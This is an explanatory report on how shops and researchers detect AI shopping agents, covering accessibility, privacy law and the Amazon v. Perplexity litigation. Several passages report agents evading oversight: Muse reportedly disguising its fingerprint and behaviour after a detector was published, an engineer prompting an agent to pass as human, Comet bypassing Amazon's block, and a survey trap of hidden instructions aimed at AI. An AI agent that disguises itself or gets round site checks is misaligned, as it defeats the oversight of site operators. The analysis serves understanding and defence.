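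These figures don't show how often detectors flag disabled people. There appears to be no published false positive rate for users of screen readers, switches or voice control, and the closest evidence is about CAPTCHAs. *The Accessibility Problem With Authentication Methods Like CAPTCHA* (Smashing Magazine, 2025) reports that screen reader users in a 2023–24 survey by WebAIM, an accessibility organisation, ranked CAPTCHAs as the most problematic item on the web, ahead of ambiguous links and missing image descriptions.

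Bot checks that run in the background don't require users to solve a puzzle. CaptchaFox, which sells such checks, presents them as the accessible approach in its page *screen reader*. *Cloudflare Turnstile Accessibility*, by its competitor Friendly Captcha, argues that bot detection by script "can fail silently for entire user groups". Both could be right, because a check with no puzzle is easier for everyone it lets through, but a person it wrongly blocks has nothing to solve and may never learn why. Neither company gives error rates.

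A lack of complaints is weak evidence that a detector recognises assistive technology. Centinel Analytica's *investigate bot detection false positives* points out that a count of support tickets isn't a false positive rate, since many of the people affected never contact support. Someone who can't get through one shop's checkout can buy elsewhere. In *Web development; How to identify if a screen reader is in use*, posted to WebAIM's mailing list in 2017, Cohn guessed that Google's CAPTCHA must recognise the patterns of assistive technology because its users would otherwise be complaining.

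A shop would have trouble exempting screen reader users, because browsers don't normally tell websites that a screen reader is running, and a bot could copy any signal used to grant the exemption. Many users might accept being detected. *On Screen Reader Detection* (Roselli, 2014) describes a WebAIM survey in which 78.4% of screen reader users were very or somewhat comfortable with sites detecting their software, though the question didn't mention bots. It would be safer for the shop to stop treating a missing pointer path as evidence of automation and to rely on traces that assistive technology doesn't produce. The shop would have to test with disabled people to learn which traces those are.

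### What students and CAPTCHA solvers cannot settle

The human data in the main studies came from 56 students, 30 people using one laptop, and a public collection of CAPTCHA sessions. The confidence limits on the studies' error rates account for chance, but not for bias in who took part. For example, the CAPTCHA collection could not have included anyone who can't use a mouse.

A detector's overall false positive rate is an average over groups of customers,

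$$\text{FPR} = \sum_g w_g \,\text{FPR}_g,$$

where $w_g$ is group $g$'s share of human sessions and $\text{FPR}_g$ is the rate for that group. Suppose 1% of a shop's customers use assistive technology that leaves no pointer movement. Even a random sample of 56 customers would have a 57% chance of including none of them, and students are not a random sample of shoppers.

Suppose also that the detector flags half of this group's sessions and 0.1% of everyone else's. In 100,000 human sessions, it flags 500 from the group and 99 others. The overall error rate is only 0.6%, but the group accounts for 83% of the flagged sessions. The same customers would be flagged repeatedly, because someone who shops with a switch device does so on every visit. The shop would record a low error rate per session even though some customers could never check out.

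The shop needs to measure the detector's false positive rate separately for each group of users, since testing 10,000 more students wouldn't show how often it flags people in other groups. To show with 95% confidence that the detector flags fewer than 1% of screen reader users, the shop would need to test about 300 of them, each making one visit, and have none flagged. They should use their own devices and settings, since these affect the timing that the detector measures.

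Some disabled customers may use a browsing agent because a shop's website is hard for them to operate. The detector would correctly identify that software is controlling the browser, but blocking the visit would still shut the customer out.

### A person signs in, an agent shops, a person pays

Muse, for example, is built for shared visits. Sheasha (2026) explains in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that the user and the agent share one dedicated cloud computer with a browser. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that users can type passwords into that browser themselves. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) says that they can watch the agent browse and take over at any point, and that they must approve every purchase.

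*Meta Muse lands in a Chrome sidebar* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since November Muse has also worked from a sidebar in the user's own Chrome, where it acts only inside its own group of tabs. Tabs in one browser normally share cookies, so if a customer reads reviews in one tab while Muse fills the basket in another, the shop would record both as one session.

In the simpler case, a person signs in, an agent puts a kettle in the basket, and the person types the card number. If the shop labels the session "agent", its fraud team may reject a card that the owner entered by hand. If the shop labels the session "human" and trains a detector on it, the detector learns to classify the agent's clicks as human.

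Averages over the whole session are misleading too. Suppose the agent types 30 characters with gaps of 5 milliseconds, and the person types 20 with gaps averaging 120 milliseconds. The average gap for the session is 51 milliseconds, which is typical of neither.

A shop's session recording may also miss a person's part in the visit. When Muse asks the user to approve a purchase, the user can answer in Muse's app, so the shop records a pause and then a click by software. Southern (2026), in *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*, reports that most of the agent requests HUMAN Security observed in one month went to product and search pages rather than checkout. Users may have completed the orders themselves or only wanted to compare products.

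Agents also hand control to the user at different steps. Fullstory's *A Tale of Three Agents* compared Muse with Anthropic's Claude Duet and with Instinct, which takes instructions by text message. When the tester put a password in the instructions, Claude Duet refused to type it and asked the tester to take over the form. The other two typed it. Instinct tended to search in one session and act in another, while Muse seemed to combine separate errands in one long session. A single session may therefore contain part of an errand or several errands, and may include actions by both the agent and the user.

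### Labelling the parts of a visit

To label each part of a visit, a shop needs examples in which it knows when control passed between the user and the agent. An operator can log the moment a user presses "Take over", but the shop normally has no access to that log. The shop could instead stage handovers, with the agent's log and its own set to the same clock. Cloudflare could do the same to test Precursor.

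The detector then has to find the handover by itself. The running total of evidence, $S_n$, gives one way to do it. If a person made the first $k$ clicks of a visit and an agent made the rest, only the later clicks count as evidence of an agent, and their total is

$$S_n - S_k.$$

The rise in the running total since a possible handover point $k$ is largest when $S_k$ is smallest, so the best guess for the handover is the point where the total was lowest. The detector flags the visit once the total has risen far enough above that low point. This method, called CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), prevents a person's earlier clicks from cancelling out the agent's later ones.

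The method still needs a long stretch of agent activity. In the invented example, where a trait appears in 60% of agents' clicks and 30% of people's and the threshold is 6.86, an agent would have to click about 30 times after taking over before the method detected it. At that threshold, the method would raise a false alarm once in several thousand human clicks. An agent that takes over only to press "Place order" would go unnoticed unless that one click were very unusual.

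A shop cannot know the correct label for some stretches of a visit, such as a silent half-minute, so the labels need an "unclear" category. The scoring must also change, because a detector could label most events correctly and still miss a short handover completely. A fairer test would also measure how often the detector finds handovers and how long it takes to find them.

According to Fullstory's *Agentic Commerce is Live on Your Site. Can You See It?*, a Muse session without human help contains no highlighting, copying or pasting, so its dashboard treats these actions as signs that a person took over. The piece gives no accuracy figures. The rule would miss a person who takes over and only clicks and types. It also wouldn't work for agents that paste, as ChatGPT Agent did in Wang and colleagues' tests.

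### Surveys that people answer with AI

Researchers who run online surveys have a related problem. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes how some participants use a language model only to translate a question or polish an answer, while others have an agent complete the whole study. Rilla and colleagues regard these as the ends of a continuum with no clear cutoffs.

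They illustrate the problem with a study of their own. In a pilot, they recorded copying and pasting on a page with an open question, and 45% of participants did one or both. For the main study they added several checks:

| Check | Participants it caught |
| --- | --- |
| Two tick-box CAPTCHAs (reCAPTCHA v2) | 0.2% |
| Background score (reCAPTCHA v3) below 0.7 | 2.7% |
| Invisible text with an instruction for AI | 1.6% |
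| Attempts to copy or paste, which the survey blocked | 4.7% |

The two checks mostly flagged different people. Of the 16 participants who followed the invisible instruction, only two had low reCAPTCHA scores. Fewer than one would be expected if the checks were independent, so they may be somewhat related, but the reCAPTCHA score missed the other 14. A few participants who passed the checks gave identical nonsensical answers.

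The checks probably disagree partly because they measure different things. A participant can browse with an ordinary mouse, copy a question, including its invisible text, into a chatbot, and enter the chatbot's answer. In that case, a person operated the browser but a model wrote the text. Labels for each part of a mixed session therefore need to record both who operated the browser and who wrote what it sent. A shop would need to know who wrote a product review or a message to a seller, but would have little need to know who wrote a delivery address.

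The 45% figure also shows how easily ordinary habits can be mistaken for AI use. Rilla and colleagues describe the copying and pasting in their pilot as a sign of potential AI use, but in their introduction they report "evidently LLM-mediated responses in up to 45% of submissions", apparently the same figure. Some of those participants may have copied the question into a dictionary or drafted their answer in another program.

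Rilla and colleagues note that agents can also ask a person for help with a CAPTCHA and then continue alone. A CAPTCHA at sign-in is therefore some evidence of who was present at that moment, but it gives little indication of who is using the site later in the session.

### Muse in October 2026

Classifiers lose accuracy on unfamiliar tasks and harnesses even when the agents stay the same. Muse may be the first well-known case of a widely used agent changing soon after a company published a way to spot it.

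Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026 without publishing a User-Agent name or a signature for its browser. Meta's engineers wrote that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity", in a passage about how visits can affect the ads a user sees. Amazon blocked Muse on 20 September and complained, among other things, that the agent doesn't identify itself. Amazon also confirmed the block to CBS News for *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*. Amazon could evidently recognise Muse, but it hadn't explained how, according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*.

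In October, Fullstory published its method. Thomas had compared sessions on two measures, the number of curved pointer movements per page and the share of pauses lasting between a tenth of a second and two seconds. About 60% of people's pauses fell in that range, and about half that share of agents' pauses did. On a chart of the two measures, people and agents formed separate clusters.

The evidence for the method was thin. Thomas used about 25 sessions in what he called a tiny experiment, labelled them by watching them, and hadn't tested the method robustly on customers' traffic. The experiment was also somewhat circular, because he had picked out sessions that behaved like Muse and then found that they behaved alike.

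Fullstory gave its customers a way to track Muse with its data. Around 16 October, the Muse traffic it detected dropped sharply. Fullstory says that the agent had changed its behaviour to avoid detection and that people were still using it. The company says it used stored sessions to rebuild the detector within hours. It also says it will no longer publish its methods, because publishing them helps Meta keep Muse hidden.

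Fullstory observed the drop but inferred the explanation. A collapse in use is unlikely, because HUMAN Security still reported Muse as its largest source of agent requests in mid-November. There is also some evidence that the agent's behaviour changed. In the October write-up, one Muse visit contained 12 pointer movements over eight pages, none of them curved. In Fullstory's comparison of three agents, published around the start of December, Muse's pointer movements were the most human-like. Both observations come from Fullstory and involve different tasks, and they don't show that the change happened on 16 October.

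It is also unclear why the October drop happened. Meta might have reacted to Fullstory's article, or it might have released an unrelated update that happened to break the detector. Fingerprint's *How to Detect Meta’s Muse AI Agent Traffic* supports the broader claim that Muse tries to blend in. It reports that Muse alters its browser fingerprint and suppresses the flags that mark automated browsers. But Fingerprint sells detection too, describes its identification of Muse as inferred, and doesn't discuss the October drop.

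Meta does not appear to have replied publicly to Fullstory's claim, and no independent report appears to confirm it. Meta has responded to questions about individual retailers. When Reuters had Muse buy presents between 9 and 20 November, bot blockers stopped some purchases and others went through, according to *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026). The cosmetics chain Ulta said its automated security had blocked some of Muse's requests, but Meta said it was "inaccurate" that Ulta was blocking Muse. Whatever changed in October, some retailers' defences were apparently still stopping Muse a month later.

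Fullstory's quick repair of the detector is harder to judge than the drop in detections. Stored sessions let Fullstory compute new features without waiting for new visits, but it doesn't explain how it identified Muse's sessions once the old signs had stopped working. It could have run Muse on its own test sites again or used network addresses, which its dashboard accepts as an additional signal. Fullstory gives no error rates for either version of the detector. If it adjusted the new version until the number of detections returned to its old level, some of those detections could be of visitors other than Muse.

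Keeping detection methods secret may slow down an operator that relies on a vendor's articles, but it won't stop one that sends its agent to protected sites and notes where it gets blocked. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the detector wrongly flags people who navigate with a keyboard or a screen reader.

Fullstory predicts that agents dealing with online shops, banks and payment networks will all identify themselves by the end of 2027. Claude Duet already includes its name in its User-Agent header. Even if the prediction comes true for the large companies, a fraudster running an open-source agent would have no reason to identify it.

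### What it costs to pass for a person

A common reply to these failures is that imperfect detection is still useful because it makes automation harder. When a whole visit is monitored, a bot has to stay plausible from the first page to the last instead of passing a single check once. *BOTracle* (2024), a study of bot detection, similarly argues that behavioural and technical checks force developers to imitate people more closely. Rilla and colleagues also aim to make AI harder to use in surveys, since they doubt that anyone can eliminate its use.

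The argument is strongest for attacks that need huge numbers of visits. The 414,210 failed visits to the marketplace's sign-in page would have taken about 230 hours of browser time at two seconds each, or about 20,700 hours at three minutes each. If an hour of browser time costs 10 cents, the bill rises from $23 to about $2,070, or half a cent per attempt. That would deter an attacker who expects to earn less than that per attempt, but not one who finds a valuable account every few thousand tries.

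Imitating a person also makes a bot less effective when it relies on speed. The advantage of a bot that buys up scarce kettles is that it reaches the checkout before anyone else. If it has to read, scroll and type at a person's pace, it loses most of that advantage, and the shop benefits even if it never detects the bot.

Neither consideration applies to an agent that buys one kettle for one customer. Muse keeps working after its user closes the app, so a few extra minutes barely inconvenience the user.

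Imitating a human visitor may also be taking less effort to develop. The programmer of a scripted bot has to write humanlike behaviour into it and revise the script when a website changes, whereas a capable general agent may need only an instruction. A Fullstory engineer told an agent to browse his own site "like a human" and avoid detection, and it passed several simple checks. This was an informal test with no published success rate, and passing simple checks is much easier than passing for a person throughout a long visit. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) goes further and reports imitation sessions that the behavioural classifier released by Wang and colleagues judged to be human. An operator can also build the imitation once and give it to all its users, which spreads the development effort over millions of visits.

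Large numbers of visits that imitate people may be recognisable as a group if they all vary in the same artificial way. Sites can also make abuse more expensive without determining who or what is operating the browser. For example, limiting a scarce product to one per payment card and delivery address raises a reseller's costs however human the visits look, and the limit applies equally to people who navigate by keyboard.

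Successful imitation also changes the mix of visitors that an old rule flags. Suppose 200 of a shop's 10,000 visitors are agents, and the shop flags visits with no pointer movement. If 90% of agents and 3% of people show none, the rule flags 180 agents and 294 people. After an update to the agents, only 5% of them still lack pointer movement, so the rule flags 10 agents and the same 294 people.

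## Legal limits on recording visitors and excluding agents

When agents change and a detection rule stops catching them, a shop may be tempted to record more, such as every key press and pointer position, and to keep the data longer. Most of that extra data comes from human visitors, and US and European privacy law limits how the shop may collect and use it. Other laws affect what a site can do about the agents it finds.

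### What replay scripts collected in 2017

*No boundaries* (Englehardt, Acar and Narayanan, 2017) examined seven companies that sold session replay. The Princeton researchers used an automated browser to open the home page and five other pages on each of the 50,000 most popular websites. They planted a unique value in each page's HTML and searched the browser's outgoing traffic for it. When a company received a lot of data but the value didn't show up, they added 200 KB of text to the page and checked whether the browser sent correspondingly more data.

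Englehardt, Acar and Narayanan found the seven companies' recorders collecting page contents on 482 sites. The true number was probably higher, because many recorders capture only a sample of visits. Their follow-up post, *Website operators are in the dark about privacy violations by third-party scripts*, refers to a longer list of 8,000 sites.

The scripts sent typed text to the replay companies before the visitor had submitted the form. All the companies offered some masking, but it failed in several ways:

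- **Passwords.** The recorders skipped password fields. Some login forms designed for phones used an ordinary text field instead, so the password went into the recording.
- **Card numbers.** Fullstory's recorder left out a card number only if the site had labelled the field with a particular attribute. On a page of the clothing shop Bonobos, it sent the full number, expiry date and security code, character by character.
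- **Displayed text.** None of the companies appeared to mask this by default. On a prescription request at the pharmacy chain Walgreens, the site's own settings hid the patient's name but not the name of the drug. The patient's name had already leaked earlier in the process.
- **Pointer positions.** Walgreens hid which answers people chose to its identity questions. But the recording contained the list of options and the pointer's movements, which would probably reveal the choice.

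Even if a shop masks every field, recording pointer movement can capture some of a visitor's answers. This is a problem for agent detection, which relies on pointer movement.

Walgreens and Bonobos stopped the leaks, and Fullstory fixed a bug that exposed passwords, according to the web page for *No boundaries*, a 2020 paper by Acar, Englehardt and Narayanan. The researchers say the root causes remain, because they come from the design of the web. Some recorders have since adopted the study's main recommendation, to mask all input fields by default, but rrweb has not.

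### Habits identify people

Removing names and typed text doesn't make a recording anonymous. People are hard to track for long because they delete cookies, and their IP addresses and browser fingerprints change. But in *Rethinking Fingerprinting*, Crichton, Cranor and Christin (2025) studied data from an average of 150,000 users a day and concluded that people's browsing habits are consistent enough for a tracker to link separate identifiers that belong to the same person.

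A shop that stores precisely how long a visitor holds each key and the time between keystrokes might recognise a customer who has deleted its cookie. Typing rhythm varies from person to person, and some companies sell software that uses it to confirm that an account's owner is at the keyboard. The shop has data only from its own pages, however, while a tracking company can follow people across many websites.

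Detecting an agent often takes much less precise timing than identifying a person. In Wang and colleagues' data, the average gap between keystrokes was about 5 milliseconds for Browser Use and 120 for the students. If a recorder rounded every gap to the nearest 50 milliseconds, the two would still be easy to distinguish, but the data would hold less of the detail that sets one person apart from another. The shop could then miss agents that imitate human typing, because that detail might be the only clue.

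### Wiretap suits in the United States

Americans who object to session replay often sue under wiretap laws, which legislators wrote with telephones in mind. These plaintiffs argue that what a visitor types is a message to the website's owner, and that the company recording the session is intercepting it.

Federal law normally allows a conversation to be recorded if one party consents, so the shop's own consent is usually enough. California's Invasion of Privacy Act requires every party's consent and allows damages of $5,000 per violation, so 1,000 recorded visitors could claim $5 million in total.

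Judges disagree about whether a recording vendor is an eavesdropper. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a federal judge in California treated the vendor Fullstory as the website's tool, like a tape recorder. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), another judge in the same district asked whether the vendor was capable of using the recordings for its own purposes. The second approach is riskier for companies that sell bot detection, because many of them combine data from all their customers to improve their products.

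Parties also dispute when the vendor reads a message, because California's law covers reading it in transit. In *Torres v. Prudential* (2025), a judge ruled for the insurer Prudential because there was no evidence that its recording vendor had read messages in transit. That defence might be harder to use for a detector that analyses typed text as it arrives than for a recorder that only stores it. Analysing only the timing of the typing is safer, since courts distinguish the contents of a message from data about it.

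Two federal appeals courts dismissed lawsuits over session replay in August 2025 because the visitors hadn't shown any concrete harm. *Cook v. GameStop*, in the Third Circuit, and *Popa v. Microsoft*, in the Ninth, both concerned Microsoft's Clarity recorder. Neither visitor had identified anything private in the recording. The Ninth Circuit compared the recorder to a shop assistant who watches customers to learn which aisles are popular.

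These rulings help a shop that records only clicks and pointer movement, but they don't make session replay legal everywhere. They concern the right to sue in federal court, and a state court may apply a different test. A customer whose card number or prescription was recorded would also have a much stronger claim of harm.

Operators of browsing agents face similar claims. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* reports that two Californians filed a proposed class action over Perplexity's browser, Comet, on 27 November 2026. They allege that Comet sent Perplexity the full address of every page they visited, even after they had switched off its access to their browsing history and when they weren't using the AI assistant. The complaint relies on federal and Californian wiretap laws. The court hasn't ruled on the claims. Masking form fields would not have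 prevented the alleged harm, because a page's address can contain search terms.

### Consent and security in Europe

Two sets of European Union rules apply to session recording. The first, the ePrivacy Directive, covers data collection. It requires a site to get consent before storing or reading information on a visitor's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the visitor has asked for. The EU's data-protection regulators interpret this requirement broadly in guidelines finalised in 2024, so a script that makes the browser send back information can need consent even if it sets no cookie.

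The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers the use of personal data, lets a company process data without consent for its *legitimate interests* if the visitor's interests don't outweigh them. These can include preventing fraud and protecting a network. A legitimate interest doesn't remove the need for consent to collect the data.

Consent is a poor basis for detecting bots because a fraudster can refuse it. A shop that wants to check every visitor therefore needs an exception to the consent requirement, but the directive has no general exception for security. In 2012, the regulators accepted that a cookie for detecting repeated failed logins needs no consent, since it protects a login the user asked for. That reasoning is harder to apply to a script that monitors everyone who browses a shop. The UK now has its own version of the rules, and its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025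 lists fraud prevention as an example of a strictly necessary purpose.

A company can't avoid the need for consent just by calling a tool "security". In 2023, France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, fined the scooter-rental company Cityscoot €125,000. Most of the case concerned location tracking, but the CNIL also objected that the company used Google's reCAPTCHA without informing users or getting their consent. A shop is in a better position if its bot check is separate from the replay tool its designers use, because it can then ask for consent to the replay and argue that the narrower check is necessary.

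The GDPR's *data minimisation* rule limits a company to the personal data it needs for its purpose. The law also gives special protection to biometric data, including data on behavioural characteristics, when a company uses it to identify a particular person. This protection probably doesn't apply when a company uses typing rhythm to decide whether a visitor is software, but it may well apply when the company uses it to recognise a returning customer.

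### Collecting less

Each of these design choices reduces the harm a recording can do, at some cost to the detector:

| Choice | What it protects | What the shop loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Record the timing of key presses but not which keys | Passwords, card numbers and messages | Clues such as the wrong paste shortcut for a Mac |
| Mask all fields before upload and allow exceptions one at a time | Private fields that developers forgot to label | Detail that helps to find faults in forms |
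| Replace text with a mask of fixed length | The length of a password | The letter-by-letter filling of a field in the replay |
| Calculate pointer features in the browser and send only the results | Answers that the pointer's position would reveal | The chance to calculate new features later |
| Delete raw events after a few days | Everything in them, if someone later breaks in | Old sessions for testing a new detector or settling a dispute |

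Data has to be masked in the browser so that the vendor never receives it unmasked. Cloudflare's Precursor already follows the first row.

Short retention is probably the hardest of these for a shop to accept. Fullstory could rebuild its Muse detector quickly because it had stored old sessions. A shop could compromise by deleting customers' raw events early and keeping recordings longer only for test visits by its own agents and by people who have agreed to take part. Those recordings would be less varied than real traffic.

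### Amazon takes Perplexity to court

A site that detects an agent can block it or go to court, and Amazon has done both in its dispute with Perplexity. Kaba's *Demand to Cease and Desist*, an October 2025 letter from Amazon's lawyer, gives the company's side. According to the letter, Perplexity used Amazon accounts it managed to buy products for its users in 2024, then agreed to stop. In August 2025, Amazon noticed the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser shopping in customers' own accounts while the browser identified itself as Google Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent, and Perplexity refused. Amazon then restricted the agent's access, but within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version that got around the restriction.

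Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law that makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and also cited a similar California law.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. The central question, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), was whether Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the user's, and Chesney sided with Amazon. She ordered Perplexity to stay out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and destroy its copies of Amazon's data, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon Wins US Court Order Blocking Perplexity's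 AI Shopping Bots*. She delayed the order for a week so that Perplexity could appeal. The Ninth Circuit then suspended it during the appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports, so it never took effect.

On 4 August, a panel of three Ninth Circuit judges cancelled the injunction. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out their reasoning:

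1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The agent is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the agent itself can't break this law.
2. Comet's agent takes screenshots in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The user therefore accessed Amazon's computers, and Perplexity did not.
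3. Under the *rule of lenity*, courts read an ambiguous criminal law in favour of the accused. Amazon's interpretation could have made criminals of people who simply use an AI browser.

The panel reached the same result under the California law. That law also covers someone who causes access, but the judges again attributed the access to the user.

Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures liable in 2016 for continuing to use Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and tried to block it. The panel in Amazon's case distinguished that decision because the earlier judges had focused on authorisation and had assumed, without much analysis, that Power Ventures itself accessed Facebook's computers.

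The panel's distinction depends more on the route the data takes than on who makes the decisions. Perplexity's servers supplied the instructions for navigating Amazon's site. If those servers had also sent the resulting clicks directly to Amazon, Perplexity might have been the one accessing Amazon's computers. But a rule based on who chooses each step would also have problems, since it could treat a user who asks for a blue kettle as having no part in the purchase.

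The panel also considered the public interest. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, FindLaw reports, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

### What the ruling leaves open

The panel decided that Perplexity hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, so it avoided ruling on whether a user's permission can override a site's refusal, which Chesney had decided. It also limited its decision to the facts before it and did not rule out other claims, such as those under tort law, which covers civil wrongs like trespass.

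Different technology could produce a different result. National Law Review lists facts that might matter, such as an operator whose own servers contact the website, or an agent that acts without a specific instruction. Muse and ChatGPT Agent browse from the cloud, so their operators can't rely on the argument that worked for Comet. However, a user who directs a cloud browser might still count as the one accessing the site. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), law professor Eric Goldman points to the *Cablevision* case, where a court held that customers of a remote video-recording service made the copies themselves by pressing the button.

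If courts treat cloud agents more strictly, operators will have a reason to run agents on users' own computers, where they are hardest for websites to detect.

Contract law may give Amazon another route. The panel said in a footnote that its decision doesn't prevent Amazon from controlling access through its terms of service. In an earlier dispute, the data company hiQ won a Ninth Circuit ruling that collecting public profiles from LinkedIn was probably not hacking. But a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent injunction.

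However, the terms in Amazon's footnote are for its users, so enforcing them directly could mean suing customers, which few shops would want to do. Goldman also worries that everyday browsing could carry serious legal risk if people had to check each site's terms first. But he asks why the law shouldn't support Amazon when it has stated its wishes so clearly.

Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. If the servers played a larger part than the panel believed, the main reason for the panel's decision would be weaker. On 1 December, a judge dismissed part of the amended case but allowed claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to continue (Eslinger,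 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

The August ruling also doesn't require any site to admit agents. Amazon began blocking Muse ten days after losing its bid for a rehearing, and users were told that an unauthorised agent had violated Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon has also stopped xAI's Grok from placing orders, while eBay, United Airlines and the department-store chain Kohl's restrict or block agents, according to Realtid's *AI-agenter som shoppar blir vanligare*. The panel did not give operators a general right to get around such blocks, and *National Law Review* lists circumvention among the facts that could change a future case.

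### Who chooses the software?

Amazon compares shopping agents to food-delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. In the letter, Kaba argues that a site needs to know when an agent is acting to monitor it and protect customers' data, and cites reports of attacks that trick Comet into handing over private information. A shop also has to deal with the returns and complaints when an agent buys the wrong thing.

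There is evidence that agents make such mistakes. Realtid describes a Visa study in which 22 AI models attempted shopping tasks and failed about 43% of the time. In more than half of those failures, or over a fifth of all attempts, the agent bought a product that didn't meet the user's requirements.

Perplexity suspects Amazon of having a commercial motive. Amazon earned $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, and Perplexity's lawyers argued that "AI agents don't have eyeballs" for its ads, according to Marketing Brew's *What the Perplexity-Amazon lawsuit could mean for digital advertising* (2026). Amazon denied that this was its concern and said its reputation would suffer if customers missed cheaper products or faster delivery. But it has since been negotiating with Meta about giving Muse access, and people familiar with the talks say they depend on search results and ads, AdExchanger's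 *Amazon Muses On A New Agentic Shopping Policy; Google Offers Some Transparency* reports. Amazon's security concerns could be valid even if advertising matters more to it.

One argument for letting users choose their own agents is that they already choose the other software they use to visit websites. EFF, a digital-rights group that supported Perplexity in court, argues that users, rather than Perplexity, operate the agent. An agent can compare prices at rival shops, and it may help a customer who finds the site hard to use because of a disability. If shops can exclude agents they don't like, customers may get an incomplete comparison without realising it. A shop that sells its own agent, as Amazon does, also has an incentive to keep out competitors.

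Amazon demands both to know when an agent is present and to decide whether to admit it, though a site could ask for these separately. The first demand is easier to justify, since a user can choose an agent and still let the shop know about it. But operators have little reason to identify their agents if sites then block them. Perplexity declined to send a User-Agent name that would have made Comet's agent easy to block.

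Some shops accept agents. Walmart and Best Buy became early partners of Muse, and Best Buy's terms treat a purchase through an agent as if the customer had made it personally. The customer is therefore responsible for the order, and Best Buy doesn't have to determine whether the customer or an agent placed it. The customer also pays for the agent's mistakes, unless a payment company covers them, as American Express and Stripe do in some cases.
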